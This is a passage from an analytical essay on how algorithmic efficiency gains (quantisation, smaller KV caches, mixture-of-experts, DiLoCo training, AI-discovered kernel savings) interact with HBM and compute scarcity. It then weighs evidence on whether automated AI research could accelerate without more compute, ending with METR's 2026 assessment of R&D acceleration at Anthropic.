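These gains multiply, but developers can't repeat each method indefinitely. With both changes, the caches make up 5 of the 55 gigabytes, so removing them would add only 10% to the chip's output. Halving the bytes again would make reading them faster than doing the arithmetic. At an H100's peak speed, arithmetic limits this chip to about 10,000 tokens per second, so saving memory can raise its output at most fivefold unless the developer also reduces the arithmetic or uses a faster processor.

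### Fewer bits per number

Quantisation means storing each number with fewer bits. Developers have moved from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers in training, and some now use 4-bit ones. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so in Nvidia's NVFP4 format the chip multiplies each block of 16 numbers by a shared 8-bit scale. The scale adds half a bit per number, so moving from 8 bits to 4 saves about 44% of the storage.

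Rounding errors can slightly bias the gradients during training, and this bias can build up over many steps. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia used 4-bit numbers to train a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. The results were almost as good as with 8-bit numbers, though a small gap opened late in training.

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several 4-bit methods on models with 8 billion and 30 billion weights. With the best combination, prediction error after a trillion tokens was less than 1.2% higher than with 16-bit training for the smaller model, and less than 0.81% higher for the larger.

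These results required keeping the last 15% of the layers at 16 bits. When every layer of the smaller model was quantised, training became unstable after 300 billion tokens. If all layers are the same size, the partly quantised model averages about 6 bits per number, so the chip reads about 2.6 times less data than with 16 bits. With 4-bit numbers throughout, it would read about 3.6 times less.

The methods' ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first. Agrusa and colleagues concluded that short tests can detect serious instability but can't show which method will preserve accuracy in a long training run. Finding savings of this kind may therefore take a lot of compute.

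Quantisation also has a clear limit. Going from 16 bits to 4 halved the size of each number twice, and the size can be halved only twice more before each number is a single bit.

### Smaller KV caches

With ordinary attention, every layer of a model compares each new token with stored entries for all the earlier ones. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes three ways to shrink this cache, with savings that multiply when they are combined: making each entry smaller, keeping fewer entries for the same text, and letting several layers share entries.

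DeepSeek's recent models merge neighbouring tokens into compressed entries. A small component called an indexer then scores these entries, and the model attends only to the highest-scoring ones, 512 at a time in V4.1-Flash. This selection, called sparse attention, saves bandwidth and arithmetic but not memory capacity, because the indexer may select any of the other entries for a later token.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro needs 10% as much cache as the earlier V3.2 for a text of a million tokens, and 27% as much arithmetic for each new token. V4.1-Flash, released later in the year, needs 890 bytes of cache per token, about a quarter as much as V4-Flash. Storing the cache in 4 bits instead of 8 accounts for roughly half of that reduction, and sharing entries between layers accounts for most of the rest.

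At 890 bytes per token, a million tokens take up 890 megabytes. DeepSeek's first model would have needed 437 times as much, or about 390 gigabytes, which is more than the memory of a B300 chip. Kimi K2.6, the model in Epoch AI's earlier example, needs about 33,000 bytes per token, 37 times as much as V4.1-Flash. (The 890 bytes leave out a separate cache for the most recent tokens, which does not grow with the text.)

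DeepSeek reports that 4-bit storage reduced quality only marginally, but it kept the cache for the most recent tokens at 8 bits because that cache was more sensitive to rounding. V4.1-Flash performs better overall than V4-Flash, but it also has almost twice as many weights, and DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion, so its better performance doesn't show that compression preserves quality.

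At half a byte each, the extra weights would also take up about 134 gigabytes of memory, which equals the cache saved on 50 million tokens of text. So the newer model needs less memory in total only if each copy serves many long sessions, such as 500 of more than 100,000 tokens each.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses 49 billion per token, so it does about 3% of the arithmetic of a dense model with as many weights. A dense model could match V4-Pro's quality with fewer weights, so the real saving is smaller.

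Any saving in memory is much smaller, because the system has to keep every expert available in case a token needs it. Different sessions also use different experts. In the 30-billion-weight model that Agrusa and colleagues trained, each token uses 6 of 128 experts, plus 2 that all tokens share. If 50 sessions chose their 6 independently, a single step would use about 91% of the 128, so the chip would still read nearly all the weights.

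Mixture-of-experts models therefore mostly trade extra memory for less arithmetic. This helps when arithmetic is the limit, as it often is in training and would be in the example after the other savings, but it helps much less when HBM is scarcer.

The memory needed for a given level of ability can still fall quickly. DeepSeek found that V4.1-Flash's base model was comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with about a third of the weights. DeepSeek attributes this partly to better training data.

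### Memory outside HBM

Ordinary DRAM and flash drives cost less per gigabyte than HBM, but AI chips reach them over slower connections. A connection that carries 100 gigabytes per second can load the 2-gigabyte cache of a paused session in 20 milliseconds, less time than the example chip takes to write one token. But if the chip had to reread all 50 caches over that connection for every token, each step would take at least a second.

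Outside memory therefore suits data that a model needs only occasionally. For example, an agent's cache can sit in ordinary memory while the agent waits for a program to finish. V4.1-Flash uses flash drives or the host computer's memory to store caches for later reuse, and it needs about an eighth as much of this storage as V4-Flash.

DeepSeek also moved part of the model itself out of HBM. Besides its 552 billion main weights, V4.1-Flash has 196 billion in a component called Engram, which consists mostly of lookup tables for short token sequences. The text alone determines which table entries the model will need, so the system can fetch them from host memory in advance. At one byte per weight, this keeps up to 196 gigabytes out of HBM.

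Chip buyers may be starting to take this into account. *Astera says customers are rethinking HBM needs for AI accelerators* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that customers of Astera Labs are reconsidering how much HBM to put beside each processor. Astera sells products for connecting external memory, so it would benefit from this shift. SK Hynix's orders show no sign of weaker demand. Ordinary DRAM is also scarce, although it uses about a third as much wafer capacity per bit as HBM.

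Some chips don't use HBM. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole wafer, with SRAM memory built in among its computing circuits. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports that OpenAI's Codex-Spark model generates more than 1,000 tokens per second on this hardware. That is 25 times as fast as each session in the example, so a single AI worker could think much faster.

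SRAM takes up far more silicon per bit than DRAM, so each wafer-sized chip holds only about 44 gigabytes. The weights of Kimi K2.6 alone would fill 12 of these chips. Codex-Spark is smaller, and the blogger Goedecke thinks OpenAI probably splits it across a few.

OpenAI uses Cerebras hardware as a fast option alongside its other chips. The companies' agreement reportedly covers up to 750 megawatts over several years, while Dylan Patel expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026 alone. A much larger shift to such chips would ease the HBM shortage but increase demand for advanced logic wafers, which are also scarce.

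### Training that synchronises rarely

Other methods reduce the need for interconnect. In ordinary training, all copies of a model exchange gradients at every step. With DiLoCo, a method introduced in 2023, they exchange updates much less often. As *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) explains, each copy trains alone for a number of steps. The system then averages the changes in the copies' weights and uses the average to update a shared model, from which all the copies continue.

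In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google researchers divided the model into 24 parts and synchronised one part per step. Each part is therefore synchronised once every 24 steps, and the connections carry a small, steady flow of data instead of occasional bursts. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, so a broken or slow group of chips doesn't delay the others.

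In the earlier example of a trillion-weight model training at two sites, each site had to send 3.3 terabytes per second. Sending only 1/24 of the data at each step would reduce this to about 140 gigabytes per second, which needs two optical ports instead of 34. Google reports a larger saving, about a hundredfold, probably because ordinary training in its comparison has to pause for each exchange.

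Quality fell very little in Google's tests. A model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens in eight separate groups, averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training. On image benchmarks it averaged 58.8%, compared with 58.7%. Google found comparable results for a model with 9 billion weights.

*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) noted that researchers had rarely tested such models after fine-tuning. Google has since reported that its method does not harm later stages of training.

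Leading models are much larger than the ones in these tests. V4-Pro, for example, has more than 170 times as many weights as Google's 9-billion-weight model. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which DiLoCo worked better as models grew and, in some settings, outperformed ordinary training.

Long distances do not seem to be a serious obstacle to training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model with 12 billion weights that was trained across four regions of the United States over connections of just 2–5 gigabits per second.

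Google's method also gets more use out of unreliable hardware. The researchers simulated training on 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. When the chips were split into eight separate groups, they spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue without the failed chips. That is about 50% more useful work from the same hardware. This matters for very large clusters because the 2024 estimates of the largest possible training run assumed that chips never fail.

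The method also lets different generations of chips work on the same run, so a developer could add older chips. However, the chips within each group still need fast connections, and DiLoCo doesn't reduce the need for HBM.

### Savings that AI systems found

AI systems have begun to find such savings themselves. For example, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve made a matrix multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1% (Google DeepMind, 2025).

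The gains in 2026 were larger. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its own production kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic on the chip. These rewrites and the model's other kernel improvements reduced the total cost of serving it by 20%.

Sol also improved its own speculative decoding, a method that makes better use of memory bandwidth. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model therefore reads its weights once for all the tokens it accepts, rather than once for each. In the example, arithmetic takes 5 of the 25 milliseconds in each step, so the chip could check up to five tokens per session in the time it now takes to produce one. But after the other savings, the chip would have little spare arithmetic capacity for these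 checks.

Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model and monitored its training, intervening when hardware failed or training became unstable. Token generation became more than 15% more efficient. If this gain was separate from the 20% saving, together they gave about 44% more output for the same money. Eth and Davidson estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in early 2025. At that pace, a 44% gain would take about three months. OpenAI describes Sol's work as part of a human-led process.

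AI systems have also found new algorithms:

- Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used a language model to search for rules about which cache entries to delete. With 88% of the cache gone, the best rule scored 14 to 15 points higher than competing rules on a test of long texts. They tested it on two small models with texts of 4,000–8,000 tokens, and beating other rules doesn't mean that it matches a full cache.
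- *OPTScientist* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that discovered a new optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights. It outperformed Muon, the optimiser that DeepSeek uses, on the researchers' own training benchmark, and took up about as little memory.
- In *A-Train* (2026), a single coding agent redesigned both a training algorithm and the code that runs it. The researchers have yet to extend its checks to training spread over many machines.

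The largest speedups come from code that people had optimised less thoroughly. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the agent doubled the training speed of a large model at Klarna, a payments company, compared with a 1% saving on Gemini a year earlier. It also helped Schrödinger, a company that simulates molecules, train and run some of its models about four times as fast. A leading developer should expect smaller gains, since its engineers have already found many of the easy improvements.

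Finding these savings also takes hardware, because the agents have to run each new version to see whether it is faster. But kernel tests are short and need few chips compared with the long training runs Agrusa and colleagues needed to compare 4-bit methods.

### Longer texts and cheaper output

Developers often use these savings for more demanding work. DeepSeek used V4's smaller cache to routinely handle texts of a million tokens. If a cache takes a tenth as much memory per token but the text is ten times as long, each session needs as much memory as before.

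Reasoning models also fill their caches as they think, because each token they write adds to the text they have to process. Agents add the results of every search and program they run. OpenAI limits each tool result to 10,000 tokens by default, partly for this reason. Even after V4 had cut the cache to a tenth of V3.2's, DeepSeek still named storing and moving caches, along with the computation needed to read long inputs, as the main obstacle to cheaper service. It designed V4.1-Flash to reduce both further.

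Lower costs also attract more use, which economists call a rebound. If each token takes 20% less computing, a 25% increase in token use brings total demand for computing back to where it started. Vaughan (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 Sol Rewrote Its Own Inference Stack* that OpenAI cut the price of its smallest GPT-5.6 model by 80% and its middle one by 20% the day after it described Sol's improvements.

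Extra use can quickly absorb an efficiency gain. According to *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital, Amazon's cloud business served more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in its entire history before that. Better models probably explain much of this growth, so it does not show how strongly customers respond to price. OpenAI wrote in July that demand for its models was growing faster than capacity.

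HBM was still very scarce in October 2026, even though DeepSeek had published its savings by September. The shortage might have been worse without better algorithms, but they have not come close to ending it.

### A laboratory that wants research

A rebound in sales matters much less to a laboratory that uses its chips for research, because it can use each efficiency gain to run more AI researchers instead of serving more customers. Cheaper output may still increase demand for new chips and so raise their price. That would matter in an explosion lasting several years, but hardly at all in one lasting a few months.

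Longer texts are a bigger problem, because automated researchers need them. An AI system that works on a project for days has to keep track of code, papers and experimental results. If this makes each session's cache ten times as large, it cancels a tenfold saving in memory, for the laboratory as much as for a company serving customers.

Suppose the laboratory nevertheless gets the full gain in the example, from 2,000 to 7,300 tokens per second, and AI does all of its research work. It then has about 3.6 times as much research labour. In the production function with equal weights, progress would be about 1.7 times as fast if σ is 0.7 and 1.9 times as fast if σ is 1, so the disagreement about σ hardly matters for gains this small.

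Better algorithms may help less with experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* points out that an algorithm that makes training more efficient does so for both experiments and the largest training runs. If the laboratory uses the gain to build a more capable leading model, near-frontier experiments get larger too, and it can run no more of them than before. It can run more experiments if it keeps its leading model the same size, or if small experiments are informative enough.

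The laboratory could also move chips from running AI researchers to running experiments. If it now divides its research compute equally between the two, the gain in the example would let it run the same number of AI researchers on about 14% of its research chips. Using the rest for experiments would give them 73% more compute than they have now and raise the ceiling on research speed by 73%, without any new hardware.

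## Whether AI research can advance without more compute

More efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers and more experiments on the same chips. How much this speeds up research depends on how well thinking can replace experiments and how large an experiment must be to be informative. Most of the evidence on both points comes from three papers published in 2025.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, is the first attempt to use the behaviour of AI companies to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour.

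### When progress would run away

Their model of algorithmic progress is:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and dA/dt is how fast it improves. F is the production function behind the ceiling on research speed, K is research compute, L is research labour and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If φ is 1, the same effort always yields the same percentage gain, but if φ is lower, each further gain of that size takes more effort than the last.

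Once AI can do a researcher's job, L is the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers the company can run, which rises in proportion to A. The chips stay the same. In this model, an explosion means that the percentage growth rate of A keeps rising without limit. The table shows the conditions for an explosion, where γ is the weight of compute. The last column uses the median values from Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which in this notation are φ = 0.75, λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.5.

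| σ | Condition for an explosion | Left-hand side at those values |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.75 (no explosion) |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 1.05 (explosion) |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.35 (explosion) |

If σ is below 1, research effort levels off at the ceiling, so growth can keep accelerating only if φ is above 1. But then a fixed number of human researchers would be enough to set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

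These conditions describe the very long run. A σ of 0.91 does not meet them, but the ceiling it implies is about 1,000 times today's pace. For the first year or two of an explosion, how far σ is below 1 matters more than whether it is below 1.

In the Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson disputes the assumption that a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. K should then grow with A, as L does. Doubling both inputs doubles F for any σ, so the condition becomes φ + λ > 1 in every row of the table. With the values above, an explosion would follow even if labour could not replace experiments at all. This argument holds only if experiments on models of a given capability stay useful as the leading models improve.

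### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ by measuring how much more compute per employee companies bought as compute got cheaper relative to wages. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their headcounts come from a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. They based compute prices on chip rental rates. They took wages from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where they could, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.

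These data gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, when the relative price of compute halves, a company buys six times as much compute per employee and so spends three times as much on it. With equal weights on labour and compute, a hundred times the labour on today's chips would make progress about 35 times as fast.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which they define as:

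E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

Here x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

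The two results differ because raw compute got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. The experiments' cost rose every year because training runs grew faster than the price of computing fell. Companies meanwhile spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If the relevant price is that of raw compute, which fell, they were probably using compute in place of other inputs. If it is the cost of a near-frontier experiment, which rose, they probably couldn't do without the compute.

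Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations in several ways:

| Version | σ with research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Relative wages predicted from local pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which implies a ceiling at about 300 times today's pace with equal weights. The estimate of 1.49 has a standard error of more than 0.6, so the true value could also be below 1. The near-frontier estimate is uncertain too. Its standard error is 0.42 once Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in the data, which puts the manufacturing estimate of 0.7 just inside the usual margin of error.

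A more serious problem is that they had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and every year, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. Because the second calculation also controls for training compute, prices can explain only changes in headcount. The estimate of −0.10 therefore contains no information about how the number of experiments changed. The estimate of 2.58 mostly reflects the growth of training runs, which companies may have made larger simply because bigger models work better.

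Whitfill and Wu suggest one way to choose between the versions. If the first version were correct, controlling for training compute should not change its result. The control changes the result completely. But research compute is defined as a fraction of training compute, so the control would probably change the result even if the first version were correct. I give neither estimate much weight.

### How much compute goes to experiments

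The one-third ratio came from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that in the same year OpenAI spent about nine times as much on the rest of its research and development compute as on final training runs. That ratio is 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu assumed. Epoch AI started from reports of OpenAI's total compute spending and estimated the cost of the final training runs for models released between April 2024 and March 2025. It counted only the run that produced each released version, not the trial runs that prepared for it.

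The press figure for training probably includes many large trial runs. Either way, this kind of error does not affect the estimates of σ, because multiplying research compute by 27 for every company and year changes only the constant in the calculation. Each company also has its own constant, so lasting differences between companies do not affect the estimates either.

A changing ratio would bias both estimates of σ, and OpenAI's ratio has changed since the sample period. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If the ratio was already rising during the sample period, while compute got cheaper, both estimates are probably too low. If it was falling, they are probably too high.

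The ratio also determines how many experiments a company can run. With a ratio of one third, OpenAI would not have had enough compute to repeat its final runs. With a ratio of nine, it could have repeated them nine times, or run 900 experiments, each 1% of their combined size, if it had used no compute for synthetic data or other research.

Developers who know that something works still seem to have to find out how. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai can learn from what the leading laboratories release but still need a lot of compute for experiments.

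According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. A company that spends more of its budget on AI labour as that labour becomes better value may be using it in place of experiments. But the AI systems may mainly be replacing human programming, in which case the share of the budget spent on labour, human and AI combined, may not have risen.

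### Near-frontier experiments

Better algorithms do not let a laboratory run more near-frontier experiments if it also uses those algorithms to train a more capable leading model. Forethought gives the example of an experiment that uses 1% of a laboratory's compute. The laboratory can run only a hundred of those at a time, however good its algorithms are.

Davidson gives two reasons to think AI research could advance without more compute. First, researchers may be able to learn what they need from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of the laboratory's compute. Second, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run significantly fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, and Davidson says it has not.

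Recent growth rates support the claim for the world as a whole. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts growth in the compute used to train notable models at 4.1-fold a year, while the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If both rates had held for ten years, the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run would have fallen almost ninefold. But companies run experiments on their own chips, and OpenAI's capacity also grew about 4.1-fold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so the number may not have fallen at the leading companies.

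Even a constant number of near-frontier experiments is hard to reconcile with the hardware view. If labour could not replace these experiments, a constant number of them would mean constant research effort, and progress should have slowed as ideas got harder to find. Perhaps the growing number of researchers compensated, or perhaps the growth of compute produced much of the measured progress in some way other than through near-frontier experiments.

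### Algorithms that need scale

That other route is scale-dependent algorithms, whose advantage grows with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains the idea with a measure called compute-equivalent gain. If an old algorithm needs three times as much compute as a new one to reach the same performance, the new algorithm's gain is threefold. A scale-independent algorithm has the same gain at every scale, while a scale-dependent one might have a twofold gain in a small test and a thousandfold gain in the largest training runs.

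The best example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. It lets a model compare each word directly with all the earlier ones. The leading design before it, the LSTM, processes a text in order and keeps a running summary.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers with up to 29 million weights and small LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, then compared the compute each needed to reach the same prediction error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one. Extrapolating the trend gives a ratio of about 77 at the scale of notable models in 2017.

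Their figures imply that each tenfold increase in compute slightly more than doubles the transformer's advantage. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the advantage grows by about 63% a year. Someone who compared each year's best model with an LSTM would therefore see rapid algorithmic progress even if the algorithms stayed the same.

### Where past efficiency gains came from

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used data on hundreds of language models to estimate that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the components of a small transformer with older versions, one at a time and then together. Most changes mattered little, and none of the newer components gave as much as a twofold gain. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the transformer itself,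 made training 7.9 times as efficient at small scale. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

At the scale of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the picture is very different:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Doublings of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 1.9 |
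| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 11.7 |

The gain in the second row also depends on scale. An influential 2020 rule recommended spending a growing budget mainly on larger models, and the Chinchilla rule of 2022 corrected it. The two rules give similar results for small runs but diverge for large ones. This gain is less certain because it is unclear how many developers followed the older rule.

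The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the doublings. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or errors in the extrapolation could explain the gap.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for changes in how performance scales and found their effect negligible. But it relied on historical models, in which compute and algorithms improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. The controlled comparison is a better test of whether the transformer scales differently from the LSTM.

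Its weakness is that it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. By the Chinchilla rule, a model trained at 2023 scale would have about 10 billion weights, more than 300 times as many as the largest transformer in the experiments, and would take roughly 100,000 times as much compute to train. A small error in the trend would therefore change the 352 greatly. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two trends by 25% in either direction, the scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total. They also warn that researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and that similar work on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap.

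The study may understate how much progress depends on scale. It counts mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two other papers that found larger gains that grow with compute, one 7-fold at 10^22 operations and the other 20-fold at 10^20. Gains from better data may instead shrink with scale, since another paper found that filtering training data helps small runs but eventually hurts large ones. Nobody has a comparable measurement for reinforcement learning, which produced much of the progress after 2023. Forethought suspects that its gains also depend on scale, because a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reinforce its successes.

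### What this means for a fixed stock of chips

Forethought calculated from an earlier version of the same figures that, for someone who never used more than 10^18 operations, algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months since 2017 instead of every 7. Nearly all of that gain came from the transformer. In the revised figures, all the changes except the two scale-dependent ones together improved efficiency 2.6-fold over the six years to 2023, or one doubling every four years or more. Including the highest outside estimates for better data and tokens would raise the gain to about 13-fold, or a doubling every 19 months.

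This counts less against the software view than it may seem to, because 10^18 operations is a tiny amount of compute. A leading company would enter an intelligence explosion with perhaps a billion times as much. If a company could have used up to 1.3 × 10^22 operations per run from 2012 onward, it would have had the same 3,360-fold gain by 2023 as everyone else, most of it as soon as it adopted the transformer. A company with a large but fixed stock of chips can therefore use scale-dependent algorithms, except those that need a still larger scale.

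Forethought thinks the finding could support either side. Progress with fixed compute was slower in the past than people believed, which suggests it would be slower in future too. But if every new scale makes new methods worth using, past progress is weaker evidence of what remains to be found at today's scale. If an explosion began when training runs had reached 10^32 operations, there might be many algorithms left to find that are useless at 10^27.

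Algorithms that depend on scale are harder to discover than to use. An algorithm that depends on scale as strongly as the transformer and gives a tenfold gain in the largest run would do no better than the existing method in a test a thousandth of the size. At a ten-thousandth of the size, it would need more than twice as much compute as the existing method. Researchers who kept only the algorithms that won small tests would discard it.

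But researchers who tested it at several small sizes would see it catching up and could extrapolate, as Gundlach and colleagues did. Automated researchers could do this for thousands of ideas. The method fails if the trend changes at a larger scale, and it can fail if a small difference appears only in a long run, as happened in the tests of 4-bit training.

DeepSeek shows that a company short of chips can still make this kind of advance. According to Epoch AI, its most important innovations work best at scale. But DeepSeek was short of chips only compared with the largest American companies, so its success is weak evidence about research that relies on very small tests.

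*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case of scale dependence, in which capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A reaches T, better algorithms don't raise capability until the developer has more compute. Automating research would therefore produce a burst of progress that stopped when capability reached T².

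The same paper offers a more hopeful explanation: researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because growing compute made those algorithms worth looking for. With a fixed compute budget, they would look for methods that use it better, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. It could happen quickly if AI did the research, but the gains so far have been modest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold at 10^16 operations, even though almost every academic group could run experiments of that size.

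### A forecast for slower growth in compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen if compute kept growing, but more slowly. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, the time people take to do the software tasks that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

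In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which improves only through experiments and is unaffected by labour. If compute for training and experiments grows at a steady rate, so does efficiency. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the time horizon's.

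They tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models within each family differ in compute but share algorithms. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude. A tenfold increase in training compute lengthened the horizon roughly 2.8-fold. They do not consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattened slightly at the top.

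The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% success rate on such tasks would come seven years later than under the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the flattening in the test is real, the delays are much longer, and even a 50% success rate on week-long tasks comes seven years late instead of two.

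OpenAI's planned spending on compute roughly tripled in 2026, so the slowdown had not begun, but it was forecast to start later. A more important limitation is that the model assumes there is no software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the model applies only until such an explosion begins. The model shows how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress if extra labour did not help, but it gives no evidence on whether extra labour would help.

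In an appendix, they add human labour to the model, with σ set to 1. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. Their values also imply that r, the returns to research, is about 0.64, compared with 1.2 in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. At 0.64, the software feedback loop slows down even without a ceiling.

A sudden increase in research labour could still deliver a large one-off gain. If compute had been quadrupling each year and then stopped growing, research labour would, on these values, have to grow about 28-fold a year to keep the time horizon growing at its old pace. No company could hire that fast. But the 900-fold increase in research labour at the start of Davidson and Houlden's simulation equals about two years of such growth.

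### How companies could measure substitution

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped write, calls their earlier findings on substitution inconclusive and proposes experiments inside AI companies. A company could randomly assign its teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Using AI labour instead of people would make this cheaper. A survey would be cheaper still, and could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

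A survey of this kind could show whether σ is close to zero, but not much more. The table shows the pace of progress as a multiple of today's, assuming fixed compute and equal weights.

| σ | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 |

No manager could reliably distinguish a 38% gain from a 47% one, but the differences would be obvious with a hundred times the labour. AI agents make such a test possible for the first time. A company could give a few teams a hundred times their usual number of agents for some months while holding their compute for experiments constant.

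## What the acceleration measured in 2026 shows

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR measured how much AI had already sped up research at Anthropic. METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

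### A doubling, with wide margins

METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

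The estimate depends on which models it includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7. Someone who saw only the public models could read the data as a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Other choices of method give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

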